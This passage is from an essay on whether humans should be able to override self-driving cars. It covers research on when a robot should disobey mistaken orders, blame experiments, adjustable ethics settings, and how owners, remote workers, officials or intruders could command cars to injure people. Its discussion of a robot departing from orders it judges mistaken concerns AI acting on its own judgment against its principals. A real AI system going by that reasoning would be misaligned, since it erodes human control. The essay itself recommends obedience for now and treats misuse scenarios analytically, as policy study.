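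For a simplified case in which one decision does not affect the next, Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on its best estimate of the weights never does worse, on average, than a robot that follows every order. The two do equally well only if the human never makes a mistake. The first robot can still take the ordered action, and it treats the order as evidence of what the human wants, so it departs from the order only when all the evidence together favours something else. Suppose a passenger has asked for gentle driving on fifty trips, and then orders a sharp left turn when a gentle right would clear the obstacle. An obedient car turns sharply left, but a car that infers her wishes treats the order as a probable slip.

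The result depends on the robot having the right model of the human. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features the human cared about from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than if it had simply obeyed. They recommended that robots err on the side of obedience for now. In one method, the robot would follow every order during a trial period and check whether its model fit the orders. If it did not, the robot would go on obeying.

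Two further assumptions of the model fit crashes badly. The first is that the robot sees the true state of the world. A person who shouts "stop" may have seen a woman under the car whom the sensors missed, so the order can contain a fact about the road as well as a preference. The second is that the robot has orders to learn from, but most owners will give very few in emergencies.

For harmful commands, the assumption that matters most is that the human and the robot share the same goal. The human can make mistakes, but the formula makes the worst orders the least likely, whereas a malicious person gives a terrible order on purpose. Inferring his wishes does not help, because the robot in the model is designed to fulfil them. A car that correctly inferred its owner's wish to hit a pedestrian would carry it out more reliably than one that followed his clumsy instructions. The theorem therefore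 gives a reason to disobey mistaken orders but does not protect against someone who means harm.

### Adding up the gains and losses

Whether an override helps depends on how often people correct the car's mistakes and how often they spoil its good choices. A simple calculation shows how these combine. Take a conflict to be a situation in which a collision is likely and a human can replace the car's choice, and suppose that every wrong outcome causes one equally serious injury. Then:

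Net gain per conflict = p·c − (1 − p)·f − m

Here p is the share of conflicts in which the machine chooses badly, c is the share of those bad choices that the human corrects, f is the share of the machine's good choices that the human spoils, and m is the number of harmful commands per conflict. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Hurried human | Careful human | Careful human, better machine |
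|---|---|---|---|
| Bad machine choices, p | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Bad choices corrected, c | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Good choices spoiled, f | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Harmful commands, m | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Injuries prevented per 1,000 conflicts | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Injuries from mistaken overrides | 28.5 | 4.75 | 4.98 |
| Injuries from harmful commands | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Net gain per 1,000 conflicts | −18.6 | +35.15 | −1.08 |

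The hurried human corrects 20% of the machine's bad choices and spoils only 3% of its good ones. But the machine makes nineteen good choices for every bad one, so the override causes 18.6 more injuries per 1,000 conflicts than it prevents. To break even, the hurried human would have to correct about 57% of the bad choices. The careful human's override prevents about 35 more injuries per 1,000 conflicts than it causes. The first column might describe a passenger who grabs the wheel in traffic, and the second a remote worker who decides whether a stationary car should move off.

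In the last column, the machine makes a tenth as many mistakes, and the same careful human does slightly more harm than good. This supports Sparrow and Howard up to a point, since a human check that is worth having today may not be worth having once the software improves. But the override can remain useful even with a very good machine if the human almost never spoils a good choice. The calculation also assumes that all mistakes do equal harm. Stopping a slow car unnecessarily usually does much less damage than failing to stop it when someone is in the way, so the calculation probably underestimates the value of a stop button and overestimates that of a steering wheel.

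Harmful commands look negligible in the table, but m is the weakest term in the formula. The other terms describe what happens once a conflict has arisen. An attacker does not wait for one. He can order a car to accelerate at a pedestrian on a quiet street where no collision was likely, and so create the occasion himself. The number of harmful commands depends on how many people want to give one, how many can reach the channel and how many cars each of them can command. None of this is proportional to the number of conflicts, so it makes more sense to subtract the deliberate injuries separately:

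Net gain per year = N·[p·c − (1 − p)·f] − M

N is the number of conflicts in a year and M is the number of people injured by harmful commands. With the careful human and the original machine, 1,000 conflicts give a gain of 35.25 injuries prevented before subtracting M. An intruder who took over many cars at once and injured 36 people would wipe out the year's benefit. If the cars got better at avoiding conflicts and met only 100 a year, four deliberate injuries would cancel the benefit.

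A record without attacks is weak evidence about M, because an attacker may wait until the channel reaches more cars or until he finds a weakness in it. He can also choose his victim and the car's speed, so the injuries may be worse than those in an ordinary crash. Estimating M requires examining who can send the car a command and how the car would respond.

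## Who is blamed when a human could have overridden the car?

An override changes both how many injuries occur and whom people blame for them. Manufacturers improve their cars partly to avoid paying damages, so if the public blames the passenger who failed to press a button, the company that wrote the faulty software has less reason to fix it.

### Experiments with two drivers

The stories about Hank and his car come from a series of experiments on blame. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* reported three of them. The final version, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and six colleagues, 2020), added two more experiments and revised the analysis.

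Participants read short invented stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Some cars have a single driver, either a human or a machine. Others, like Hank's, have a main driver and a backup driver whose job is to correct the main driver's errors. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. The results were similar whether participants rated the car itself or the company behind it.

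In a "bad intervention", the main driver is on a safe course and the backup driver swerves into a pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the main driver keeps heading for a pedestrian although the next lane is empty, and the backup driver does nothing.

After a bad intervention, people blamed whoever had swerved. Humans who wrongly overrode the software received blame scores of 83 to 87, and software that wrongly overrode a human received 78 to 84. The 2018 version gave averages of 53.4 for humans and 49.8 for machines, but these include drivers who had not swerved, who scored only 16 to 24. The difference between humans and machines was too small to be statistically reliable.

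Missed interventions produced a clear difference. One experiment, with 779 participants, compared four kinds of car:

| Who drives | Blame on the machine or its maker | Blame on the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 36.3 | 75.7 |
| Human, with the machine as backup | 48.5 | 72.8 |
| Machine, with a human as backup | 59.5 | 70.2 |
| Machine only | 75.6 | 32.6 |

Adding a human backup to a fully automated car reduced the machine's blame by 16 points, even though the machine made the same error. The human's blame more than doubled, to almost the level of someone driving an ordinary car. Having a backup does not by itself explain the machine's lower score, because in another experiment, with 786 participants, a machine that drove badly received a blame score of 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a human.

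Awad and Levine did not settle on a reason. Participants in the 2018 version rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the software probably do not explain the result. Earlier research on causation suggests that people find a voluntary act a better explanation of an event than a physical cause, and they may see a car's software as more like a physical cause.

### Dilemmas and a wider sample

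The difference was much smaller in dilemmas, where the car could hit either one pedestrian or five. In a missed intervention, neither driver swerved away from the five. The 2018 version found no significant difference between humans and machines. After dropping the ratings of the car's programmer, Awad and Levine found that humans scored 3.6 points higher, compared with about 17 points in the two experiments on plain errors.

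In the 2018 figures, blame ratings for the machine in the dilemmas stayed between 35 and 37 whether or not it shared control with a human. All the ratings were low, perhaps because many people doubt that a driver should swerve into one person to spare five. An override therefore seems to shield a manufacturer from blame mainly when its software makes an obvious error, such as failing to brake for someone in plain view, and much less when the software has to choose between victims.

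For the two later experiments, the researchers rewrote the missed-intervention scenarios to look like newspaper articles. The 375 people recruited online for one experiment blamed the human 10.7 points more than the machine. The gap was only 2.6 points in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read the same articles, although 33 of the 40 demographic groups the researchers examined still blamed the human more.

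Awad and Levine count this as a replication, and the result is statistically significant. But a jury is closer to the representative sample than to a group of online survey-takers, so the small gap is probably the better guide to how jurors would assign blame. Neither of the later experiments included a fully automated car, so they cannot show whether people in a wider population blame the machine less when a human shares control.

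### An override that nobody used

The backup driver in these stories has a duty to watch the road, but a passenger with an optional override might not. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues studied a situation closer to the passenger's in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*. They found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake merely because the human could have switched to manual control.

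*The Illusion of Control*, an article from the American science-advocacy group ACSH, describes one survey in which 454 Americans read a story about a fully autonomous car that injures a child by mistake. The car had an override in only some versions of the story. When it did, participants saw the human as more of a cause of the injury and thought more about what he could have done differently. Both were associated with more blame.

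People may blame a driver even when they realise he could have done little to prevent the crash. TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes an experiment by Niek Beckers and colleagues. Participants recognised that drivers of partly automated cars are less able to avoid a crash, but still held them primarily responsible. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would call this unfair if the driver had no real chance to intervene.

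Louis Longin and colleagues at LMU Munich studied how people assign credit and blame when an AI system warns a driver. People gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided the accident than blame when the driver failed to. If people judge overrides the same way, a manufacturer could share the praise when a human prevents a crash, while the human takes most of the blame for failing to prevent one.

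### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had only limited control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when it was actually losing water through a jammed valve. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the readings the operators relied on were misleading. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters. News coverage still focused on human error.

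Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, is more relevant to cars. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. A similar rule for cars would let a manufacturer meet its obligations by sounding an alert, even if few drivers could respond well in the time allowed.

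Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. Elish concluded that a moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident gets immediate publicity. Blame also depends on whether the operator could see that something was wrong.

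A fatal car crash with somebody at the wheel usually meets both conditions. After the Tempe crash, news coverage soon focused on the operator, partly because video showed her looking down. She deserved much of the blame, but Elish worries that blaming the operator can distract people from the company that designed the job and the software.

Requiring a driver to verify the car's decisions can create a moral crumple zone too. Elish describes a 2015 Tesla proposal to have drivers approve each automated lane change by clicking the turn signal. A driver who clicks out of habit adds almost no safety, but if the car then hits a motorcyclist, the company can point out that a human approved the manoeuvre.

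### Do people want a human to decide?

The public's wish for human control is an argument for having an override, even if it changes who is blamed. Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked about 240 people whether a human driver or a computer program should make life-and-death decisions on the road. On a five-point scale for permissibility, participants gave the human driver an average of 4.33 and the program 2.80.

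Expecting machines to decide badly is only one reason people object to them making decisions. In another experiment, participants judged a decision by either a computer or a doctor to go ahead with risky surgery on a child. Although the operation succeeded, they found the decision more permissible when the doctor made it (3.43 versus 2.71). They also thought the computer was much less able than the doctor to think and feel, and the difference in perceived thinking ability statistically accounted for much of the gap in permissibility.

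Bigman and Gray then tested whether people would accept a machine as an adviser. They described the same surgical dilemma to 100 people and asked who should decide. Most of them, 64, chose the doctor after a recommendation from the computer, while 32 chose the doctor alone and four chose the computer. Bigman and Gray called this experiment relatively inconclusive.

This research provides little evidence about crash decisions. A doctor has time to read a recommendation and think it over, whereas a driver may have less than a second. The options also left out the arrangement closest to an override, in which the machine acts unless the human stops it. The driving experiment compared a human driver with a program and did not include a car with both, so it can't show that an override would make people trust a self-driving car more.

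More recent work suggests that people are wary even of a machine that only advises. Myers and Everett (2025) ran four experiments with 2,604 participants, described in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. The university's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* reports that people disliked moral advice from an AI more than identical advice from a human, and were especially wary of utilitarian advice, which aims at the best overall result. A remote worker who shared this distrust might reject a good plan because a machine had proposed it. The wish for human control would then cause some of the mistaken overrides that make a human check dangerous.

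### From vignettes to verdicts

Vignettes are useful for isolating a cause. The researchers assign the stories at random, so if two versions differ only in whether the car has an override, the override must explain any reliable difference in blame. Vignettes are less useful for predicting a verdict, because jurors spend days on a case, hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. An engineer might explain how few seconds the human had, or a lawyer might play a video of her watching television.

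Awad and Levine acknowledge that real cases bring emotional details and public commentary that their hypothetical stories leave out. But they argue that such stories mislead more about how people would act than about how they judge others. They also doubt that a judge's instructions can fully remove a jury's biases.

How a court asks about blame may also matter. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* studied how people assign blame when they see an AI as having a human-like mind. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants who saw the AI this way blamed the company less when they had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. Awad and Levine asked for separate ratings, whereas civil juries often divide fault into percentages.

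Suppose a jury splits $10 million in damages in proportion to the ratings in the table. The manufacturer would pay about $7 million if the car were fully automated and about $4.6 million if it had a human backup. If the human managed to use the override in only one crash out of a hundred, the override would save one pedestrian, and the manufacturer would pay about $2.4 million less in each of the other 99 crashes. The manufacturer would also gain less from improving its software, because each crash it prevented would have cost it less.

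No study has shown that juries convert blame into damages like this. But the manufacturer benefits even if people blame the human and the machine equally, because someone else can now share the damages. It also benefits when the human overrides the car by mistake, since the machine and its maker received blame scores of only 16 to 22 in those cases.

Legislatures do not have to follow the public's instincts about who should pay. They could make the manufacturer pay whenever its system was driving, or protect the human from liability unless the company can prove that she had enough time to act. Awad and Levine recommend national safety standards instead of leaving the matter to juries. They point out that until the 1960s American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to occupants, because people blamed crashes on drivers. Carmakers improved their designs only after new laws required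 cars to protect occupants in a crash.

This reply is convincing about damages, but such rules do not remove every effect of misplaced blame. Elish warns that public perceptions can enter official accident reports, and that people who believe they are at fault may never claim their legal rights. A prosecutor could also still charge the person at the wheel, even when a rule makes the company pay.

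None of these experiments involves a human who overrides the car to hurt someone. The closest case is the bad intervention in which a human swerves into a pedestrian, but the researchers treat the swerve as an error. People would presumably blame a deliberate attacker at least as much. It is less clear how much they would blame the company that provided the override, especially if it knew that someone could use it as a weapon and did nothing to prevent that.

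## May owners choose in advance how their car behaves in a crash?

An owner chooses an ethics setting before the journey, with time to think about it, and the software applies it in an emergency without waiting for her. Lack of time often makes it seem unfair to blame someone for not overriding the car, but it does not excuse her choice of setting. However, she has to choose without knowing who will be in the road, how many people there will be or how badly each is likely to be hurt.

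### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagined a dial with three positions. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and in egoistic mode it always sacrifices other people to save its passengers. In impartial mode every life counts equally and the car minimises the number of deaths. If that number would be the same either way, it follows a default or chooses at random.

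These modes are enough only if the car can predict with certainty who will die. For uncertain cases, Contissa and colleagues described a dial that turns continuously from 0 to 1. Its position, x, is the weight of a passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight of a stranger's. At 0.6, a passenger counts 1.5 times as much as a stranger. The car uses these weights as the severities in Goodall's formula and takes the path with the lower result.

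Suppose that swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and that carrying on has a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian.

| Dial position | Swerve (passenger at risk) | Carry on (pedestrian at risk) | The car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, mildly altruistic | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Swerve |
| 0.5, impartial | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | Swerve |
| 0.6, mildly egoistic | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Carry on |

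The choice changes at a dial position of about 0.58. If the pedestrian's risk were 90% instead of 70%, the car would swerve even at 0.6, because carrying on would score 0.36. With four passengers and two pedestrians facing those same risks, the totals would be 1.2 for swerving and 0.72 for carrying on, so the car would carry on. Someone who picks 0.6 has therefore set how much her life counts relative to a pedestrian's, but which of them the car protects still depends on the circumstances.

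The ethical knob has no effect when only strangers are in danger. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, Contissa and colleagues propose that it minimise deaths, whatever setting the passenger chose. The car therefore still needs a rule written by someone other than the passenger.

### Whose decision is it?

The philosopher Jason Millar argued in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) that some of these choices belong to the person in the car. In his example, a child trips and falls in front of a narrow mountain tunnel as your car approaches, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill you. Millar regarded this as an end-of-life decision. Doctors may not impose chemotherapy or resuscitation on a patient who refuses it, and he thought engineers had no more authority to impose an answer on a driver. He called doing so "paternalism by design".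 Millar thought an elderly driver might reasonably always choose the wall and other people might reasonably never choose it. He wanted cars to ask only about choices serious enough to need consent.

Sparrow and Howard's point about endangering others without their consent weakens the medical comparison. A patient who refuses treatment risks only her own life, whereas the child in the road has not agreed to any risk. Yet Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

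Contissa and colleagues had a legal reason for leaving the choice to the passenger. Many legal systems excuse people who harm someone else to escape a serious and present danger, if they did not cause the danger and the harm is proportionate. A driver who kills a pedestrian rather than swerve to his own death may be able to use this defence. A programmer who codes the same choice is in no danger, so the defence might fail. Contissa and colleagues thought that no legal system would excuse a programmer for making a car kill several people to save one. With the knob, the person making the choice is again the one whose life is at stake.

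The defence requires a present danger, and a passenger who turns the dial in her driveway is safe. Contissa and colleagues thought the defence might still apply, because she is preparing for a danger to her own life, but they doubted that it would cover extreme settings. With the dial at 0.99, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 2% risk of death. They wanted legislators or courts to limit how selfish a setting could be, and they would hold the manufacturer liable as well as the passenger if the dial could go past that limit. Even within the limit, the passenger might have to pay damages, and her insurer could charge more for a selfish setting.

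### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that personal settings would leave everybody worse off, including the people who chose them. Pan (2022) summarises their example in *Autonomous cars*. One car carries two people and another carries one, each person is equally likely to be in any seat, and the occupants of one car must die. If both cars minimise deaths, one person dies. If both protect their own occupants, an average of 1.5 people die.

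To see why people would still choose the selfish setting, suppose chance decides which of the two cars controls the outcome, and you are one of the three travellers. The table gives your probability of dying.

| | The other car minimises deaths | The other car protects its occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Your car protects its occupants | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If both cars minimise deaths, you die only if you are the one travelling alone, so your risk is 1/3. If only your car is selfish, you are safe whenever it is in control and otherwise die only if you are alone, so your risk falls to 1/6. If only the other car is selfish, you die whenever it is in control, and also when your car is in control and you are alone, so your risk rises to 2/3.

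Whatever the other car does, you are safer with the selfish setting. But if everybody chooses it, everybody's risk rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other but do worse when both do it. Gogoll and Müller concluded that the state should impose one setting on all cars, which they summed up as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" (quoted in Bracanović).

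The argument is sound for someone who does not know which seat she will occupy, but less persuasive for a commuter who always drives alone. When she faces a crash with a car carrying two people, she dies every time under the mandatory setting, whereas she would die half the time if both cars had selfish settings. She may still accept the rule because she or her children are sometimes passengers or pedestrians, but it isn't automatically in her own interest.

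A higher insurance premium for selfish settings could also resolve the dilemma, without a mandate. Suppose a driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of meeting the situation in the table. The selfish setting cuts her risk by 1/6 in that situation, or by 1 in 600,000 a year. If she would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, the setting is worth about $17 a year to her, and a larger surcharge would remove her incentive to choose it. These figures are invented, but such dilemmas are probably rare enough that a modest surcharge would work.

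A mandate could also cause more deaths by putting people off automated cars. In surveys described by Contissa and colleagues, Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues found that people wanted others to use cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protected them. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a CESifo working paper, models the trade-off for a regulator, since making cars less harmful in a crash may reduce the number of people willing to use them. For example, suppose that over some distance human drivers cause 100 deaths, automated cars that put their occupants first cause 20, and automated cars that minimise harm cause 19. If cars that put their occupants first account for 60% of travel and human drivers for the rest, there are 52 deaths. If a mandate makes all automated cars minimise harm but cuts their share of travel to 55%, there are about 55 deaths, even though each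 automated car is safer.

Whoever writes the mandatory setting must also decide what it means to minimise harm. Contissa and colleagues compared two answers in a case where carrying on has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, while swerving exposes each of three passers-by to a 60% chance of death. A car that minimises expected deaths carries on, because the expected toll is 0.9 deaths rather than 1.8. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed that cars instead protect whoever would be worst off, a principle he took from John Rawls. A car following that principle swerves, because this lowers the highest risk to any one person from 90% to 60%. Contissa and colleagues found that result counterintuitive, since swerving doubles the risk for someone with an equal chance of being any of the four. Most people would probably agree, but the state would still be imposing a contested theory on those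 who didn't.

Bracanović rejected both personal and mandatory settings because they use some people merely as a means of saving others. He compared the mandatory setting to John Harris's imaginary survival lottery, in which a computer selects healthy people at random and doctors kill them so that their organs can save a larger number of patients. Even if such a lottery saved lives, people would live in fear of it. The comparison fits a car that swerves into a bystander on the pavement, who was in no danger until the car turned, but it fits less well when everyone involved is already in the path of the crash.

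Bracanović therefore wanted cars to have no rules for choosing one life over another. Such a car would still have to act in a crash, for instance by braking in its lane, which puts whoever is ahead at risk. But nobody would have selected the victim, and owners would have no setting to misuse.

### What owners can choose today

No carmaker appears to sell a car with an ethics setting in 2026. The ethical knob was a thought experiment, and the best-known statement by a manufacturer described a fixed policy. *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) recounts that Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes told an interviewer in 2016 that the company's self-driving cars would always put their owners first. After a public outcry, he said that his remarks had been taken out of context and that Mercedes had not decided. The episode gives other carmakers a commercial reason not to advertise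 a preference, let alone offer owners a choice.

Many ordinary cars let the driver choose a style, such as comfort or sport, and an automated car could offer a similar choice between cautious and brisk driving. The style affects speed, acceleration and the distance to the car ahead. It can shift risk onto other people, even though it contains no instruction about whom to protect when a crash is unavoidable. Suppose a cautious car passes a row of parked vehicles at 40 km/h and a brisk one at 50 km/h, and a child steps out 8 metres ahead. If both brake immediately at 8 m/s², the cautious car stops just short of the child and the brisk one hits her at about 29 km/h. Such situations are much more common than a choice between two victims, so a regulator worried about owners endangering strangers should probably look at driving styles first.

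### When a setting becomes a harmful command

Patrick Lin, an American philosopher, called adjustable ethics settings a "terrible idea". Nyholm explains that Lin feared some owners would choose settings based on racist ideologies or other unacceptable outlooks. Lin also objected that a setting makes the owner responsible for premeditated harm. An owner who told the car months earlier to protect her over other people accepted in advance that someone else might die, unlike a driver who swerves in panic and kills a cyclist.

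A preference for the occupants is not in itself a command to harm, because its purpose is to keep them alive. The owner does not care who the stranger is and would be just as happy if the car missed everybody. The dial also gives all strangers the same weight, so an owner could not use it to act on a grudge. Suppose the car must hit one of two people and its occupants are safe either way. The person on the left has a 30% chance of dying if hit, and the person on the right has a 50% chance. With the dial at 0.6, each stranger has a weight of 0.4. Multiplying that weight by each person's risk gives 0.12 for the left and 0.20 for the right, so the car goes left, where the score is lower.

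Now suppose the owner can enter a separate weight for a group he despises, and the person on the right belongs to it. If he reduces that group's weight to 0.1, the score on the right falls to 0.05 and the car hits the person more likely to die. The owner is no safer, and the setting's only effect is to injure someone the car would otherwise have avoided, which makes it a harmful command. The same is true if he singles out one person instead of a group. A negative weight would be worse, because the car would count that person's death as a benefit and steer towards her even on an otherwise empty road.

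The purpose of the setting matters, as well as who bears the risk. Nyholm mentions Goodall's example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car that minimises harm may hit the rider with the helmet because he is more likely to survive. That is unfair to people who wear helmets and may discourage others from wearing them, but nobody chose the rule in order to injure helmet wearers.

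Nyholm suggests a compromise in which every car must stay within certain limits, but some people may choose to be more altruistic than others. The ethical knob, for example, could stop at 0.5. An owner could then choose to sacrifice herself, but she could not count strangers for less than her passengers or enter a group or a name. These limits answer Lin's fear of racist settings, provided that nobody can tamper with them. They also largely answer his point about premeditation, because the owner has not planned to save herself at a stranger's expense. Nyholm adds that giving owners some choice might make it easier to hold them responsible for the results. Lin saw this responsibility as a burden on the owner, but it could benefit everyone else.

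The compromise also has problems. An altruistic owner could sacrifice a passenger who never agreed to it, so the altruistic setting would need the consent of every adult on board and should be disabled when the car carries children. And if Gogoll and Müller are right about self-interest, nearly everybody would leave the dial at 0.5. The limited menu would then work much like their mandatory setting, with an exception for the few who want to give up their own protection.

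Limiting the settings owners can choose does not guarantee that the car will treat strangers equally. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, imagine a coffee machine that decides whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, and nobody has ordered it to discriminate, but its program has that effect. A car's software could likewise expose one group to more danger even if no setting was designed to harm that group. Regulators would have to test whom the car endangers as well as review the settings it offers.

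Even a well-meant option can make targeting easier. Contissa and colleagues suggested extending the egoistic mode to protect the passenger's family or other loved ones. The car only needs to detect occupied seats to protect those inside it, but it has to recognise loved ones on the pavement to protect them. A car that can recognise its owner's daughter in order to spare her could use the same function to recognise his former wife and hit her. A regulator who permits an ethics setting should therefore not let it recognise individuals, even when the stated purpose is to protect them.

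## How could a command be used to injure someone deliberately?

Almost anyone can already use an ordinary car as a weapon by driving it into a crowd, so someone who wants to hurt people does not need a self-driving car or an ethics setting. It is fair to ask, then, why a channel for commanding automated cars should cause much extra worry.

### Ordinary cars as weapons

Figures on vehicle attacks strongly support this objection. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) counted 27 attacks worldwide between November 2024 and July 2025 that killed 76 people. About half of them died in one attack in Guangdong, China, where a man angry about his divorce settlement drove into people exercising at a stadium. Jenkins and Butterworth have counted 270 attacks since 2013, which killed 480 people and injured 2,757. Of these attacks, 85 were in the United States and 70 were in Israel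 and the Palestinian Territories.

Such totals depend heavily on what researchers include. Jenkins and Butterworth count attacks on the general public and leave out road rage, attacks on government targets and attacks on people the driver knew. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Hostile Vehicle Attacks* covers any serious, deliberate attempt to intimidate, injure or kill someone with a vehicle. It counts nearly 800 incidents since January 2021 and treats that as a minimum. Rodde and Olmstead (2025), in *Into the Crowd*, count only terrorist rammings in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. They found 18 between January 2014 and March 2025, which killed 152 people, 98 of them in the 2016 lorry attacks in Nice and Berlin.

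The attackers rarely had trouble getting a vehicle. They owned it in nine of the 18 terrorist cases, rented it in seven and stole it in two. Rodde and Olmstead describe ramming as a tactic that takes little skill and usually involves no crime beforehand. Most attackers also needed no help. Jenkins and Butterworth count 350 perpetrators, including passengers who shot or stabbed people, across the 324 attacks in their full database. A driverless car would offer a lone attacker of this kind very little he does not already have.

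In July 2025 a man whom staff had reportedly removed from a Los Angeles venue drove his car into a crowd outside a nightclub and injured at least 37 people. In a robotaxi with no controls except a stop lever, he could have chosen the destination, but the software would still have tried to avoid the people on the pavement. Automation could therefore stop people who act in a rage from using a car as a weapon, unless designers include an override that allows it.

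### Did automatic braking shorten the Berlin attack?

An ordinary lorry used in an attack seems to have stopped against the attacker's wishes. On 19 December 2016 Anis Amri drove the hijacked lorry into a Christmas market in Berlin, killing 11 people. He had also murdered the lorry's original driver, who was Polish.

DW's *Automatic brakes stopped Berlin truck* (2016) summarised an investigation by the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the broadcasters NDR and WDR, which found that an automatic braking system had stopped the lorry after 70 to 80 metres. The Independent attributed the same finding to investigators. DW reported that the system braked because it sensed a collision, while The Independent reported that it detected obstacles and got no response from the cab. The European Union had adopted rules requiring such systems in new lorries to reduce rear-end collisions.

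The finding is probable but not proven, because it comes from press reports of what investigators believed rather than a published reconstruction of the crash. Nobody knows how much further Amri would have driven, so the number of lives the braking saved is also unknown. In Nice five months earlier, a man drove a lorry more than a kilometre along a crowded promenade and killed 86 people, but the street, the crowd and the driver were different.

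If the reports are right, the lorry's software stopped an attack without identifying it as one. It would presumably have braked the same way if the driver had fallen asleep. This is encouraging for self-driving cars, because detecting an obstacle is much easier than working out what a person intends.

After a man killed ten people with a van in Toronto in April 2018, the University of Waterloo's *Toronto van attack* (2018) raised the question of whether automatic brakes could have helped. In Germany, a petitioner asked for new cars to detect collisions with people, stop, and stay stopped for an hour. The German parliament (Bundestag, 2025) closed the petition without granting it. Its petitions committee explained that a driver must be able to override an approved emergency braking system, for example when the car brakes for no reason or is about to stop on a level crossing. The committee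 added that current systems cannot reliably tell a person from an object, and concluded that they are unsuitable for preventing deliberate collisions.

The committee's second point is a good reason not to immobilise a car for an hour after every bump, but a weaker reason to dismiss braking, since the Berlin lorry apparently stopped without having to distinguish people from market stalls. The override is a more serious limitation. Amri evidently did not cancel the braking, but another attacker might, as might a malicious occupant of a self-driving car with the same kind of override. In December 2024 a man drove a rented BMW for 400 metres through the Christmas market in Magdeburg, killing six people and injuring 299.

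### Who might give the order

An occupant might deliberately hurt someone for much the same reasons as the driver of an ordinary car, such as rage, despair or ideology. How much damage she can do depends on the controls. A steering wheel that always overrides the software gives her as much control as an ordinary driver. Even with only a stop lever, she could endanger the other people on board by stopping suddenly in fast traffic. In either case she controls only one car and is inside it, where police can find her. Some experimental driving models also take spoken or written instructions, and researchers have not yet established that they would reliably refuse a harmful one.

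An owner who is away from his car still has legitimate access to it. He might want to injure a former partner or a business rival, and he may know where that person will be. He could not use a conventional car to do this remotely, because it stays where he parked it when nobody is inside. Even companies that monitored their vehicles closely used to have little remote control over them. Three days after the Berlin attack, Fortune (2016) reported that hauliers increasingly tracked their lorries in real time, but that security experts did not think the technology could stop a hijacked one.

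A remote stop command would have been very useful that evening, and it is much harder to hurt anyone with it than with a command to drive on past an obstacle. Designers could therefore let absent owners stop the car and choose its destination without letting them control how it responds to people in its path.

Remote workers have access to the cars because their job requires it. One of them might misuse it because he has a grievance against the company, or because a criminal has bribed or threatened him. A remote driver who controls the steering and pedals could do roughly what a driver in the car could do, but without physical danger to himself. A remote assistant has less power, because the automated driving system continues to brake for the people it detects. His instructions become dangerous when his description of the scene overrides the system's, as it must if he is to correct its mistakes.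 He may also deal with many cars during a shift, although usually one at a time.

Commands from officials are the hardest to classify, because officials may believe that the harm is justified. Many people would approve if a police officer ordered an empty car to hit a gunman who was shooting at a crowd, but other officials might use the same power against a political opponent or a private enemy. Even an order to pull over can expose a passenger to attack by someone waiting at the roadside. Officials would also tend to have broad access, and a power to command cars of every make would reach far more vehicles than any single owner or company could.

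An intruder could be working for himself, for terrorists or extortionists, or for a hostile government. He may control one car if he takes over its owner's account, or be able to command a whole fleet if he takes over a channel that serves it.

### Distance and anonymity

About 27% of the perpetrators in Jenkins and Butterworth's database died (96 people). Jenkins and Butterworth compare this with the odds facing a British infantryman in the trenches of the First World War. An attacker who survives can expect a long prison sentence. Jenkins and Butterworth suggest that these risks may explain why vehicle attacks have come in clusters but have not multiplied as airline hijackings did in the late 1960s.

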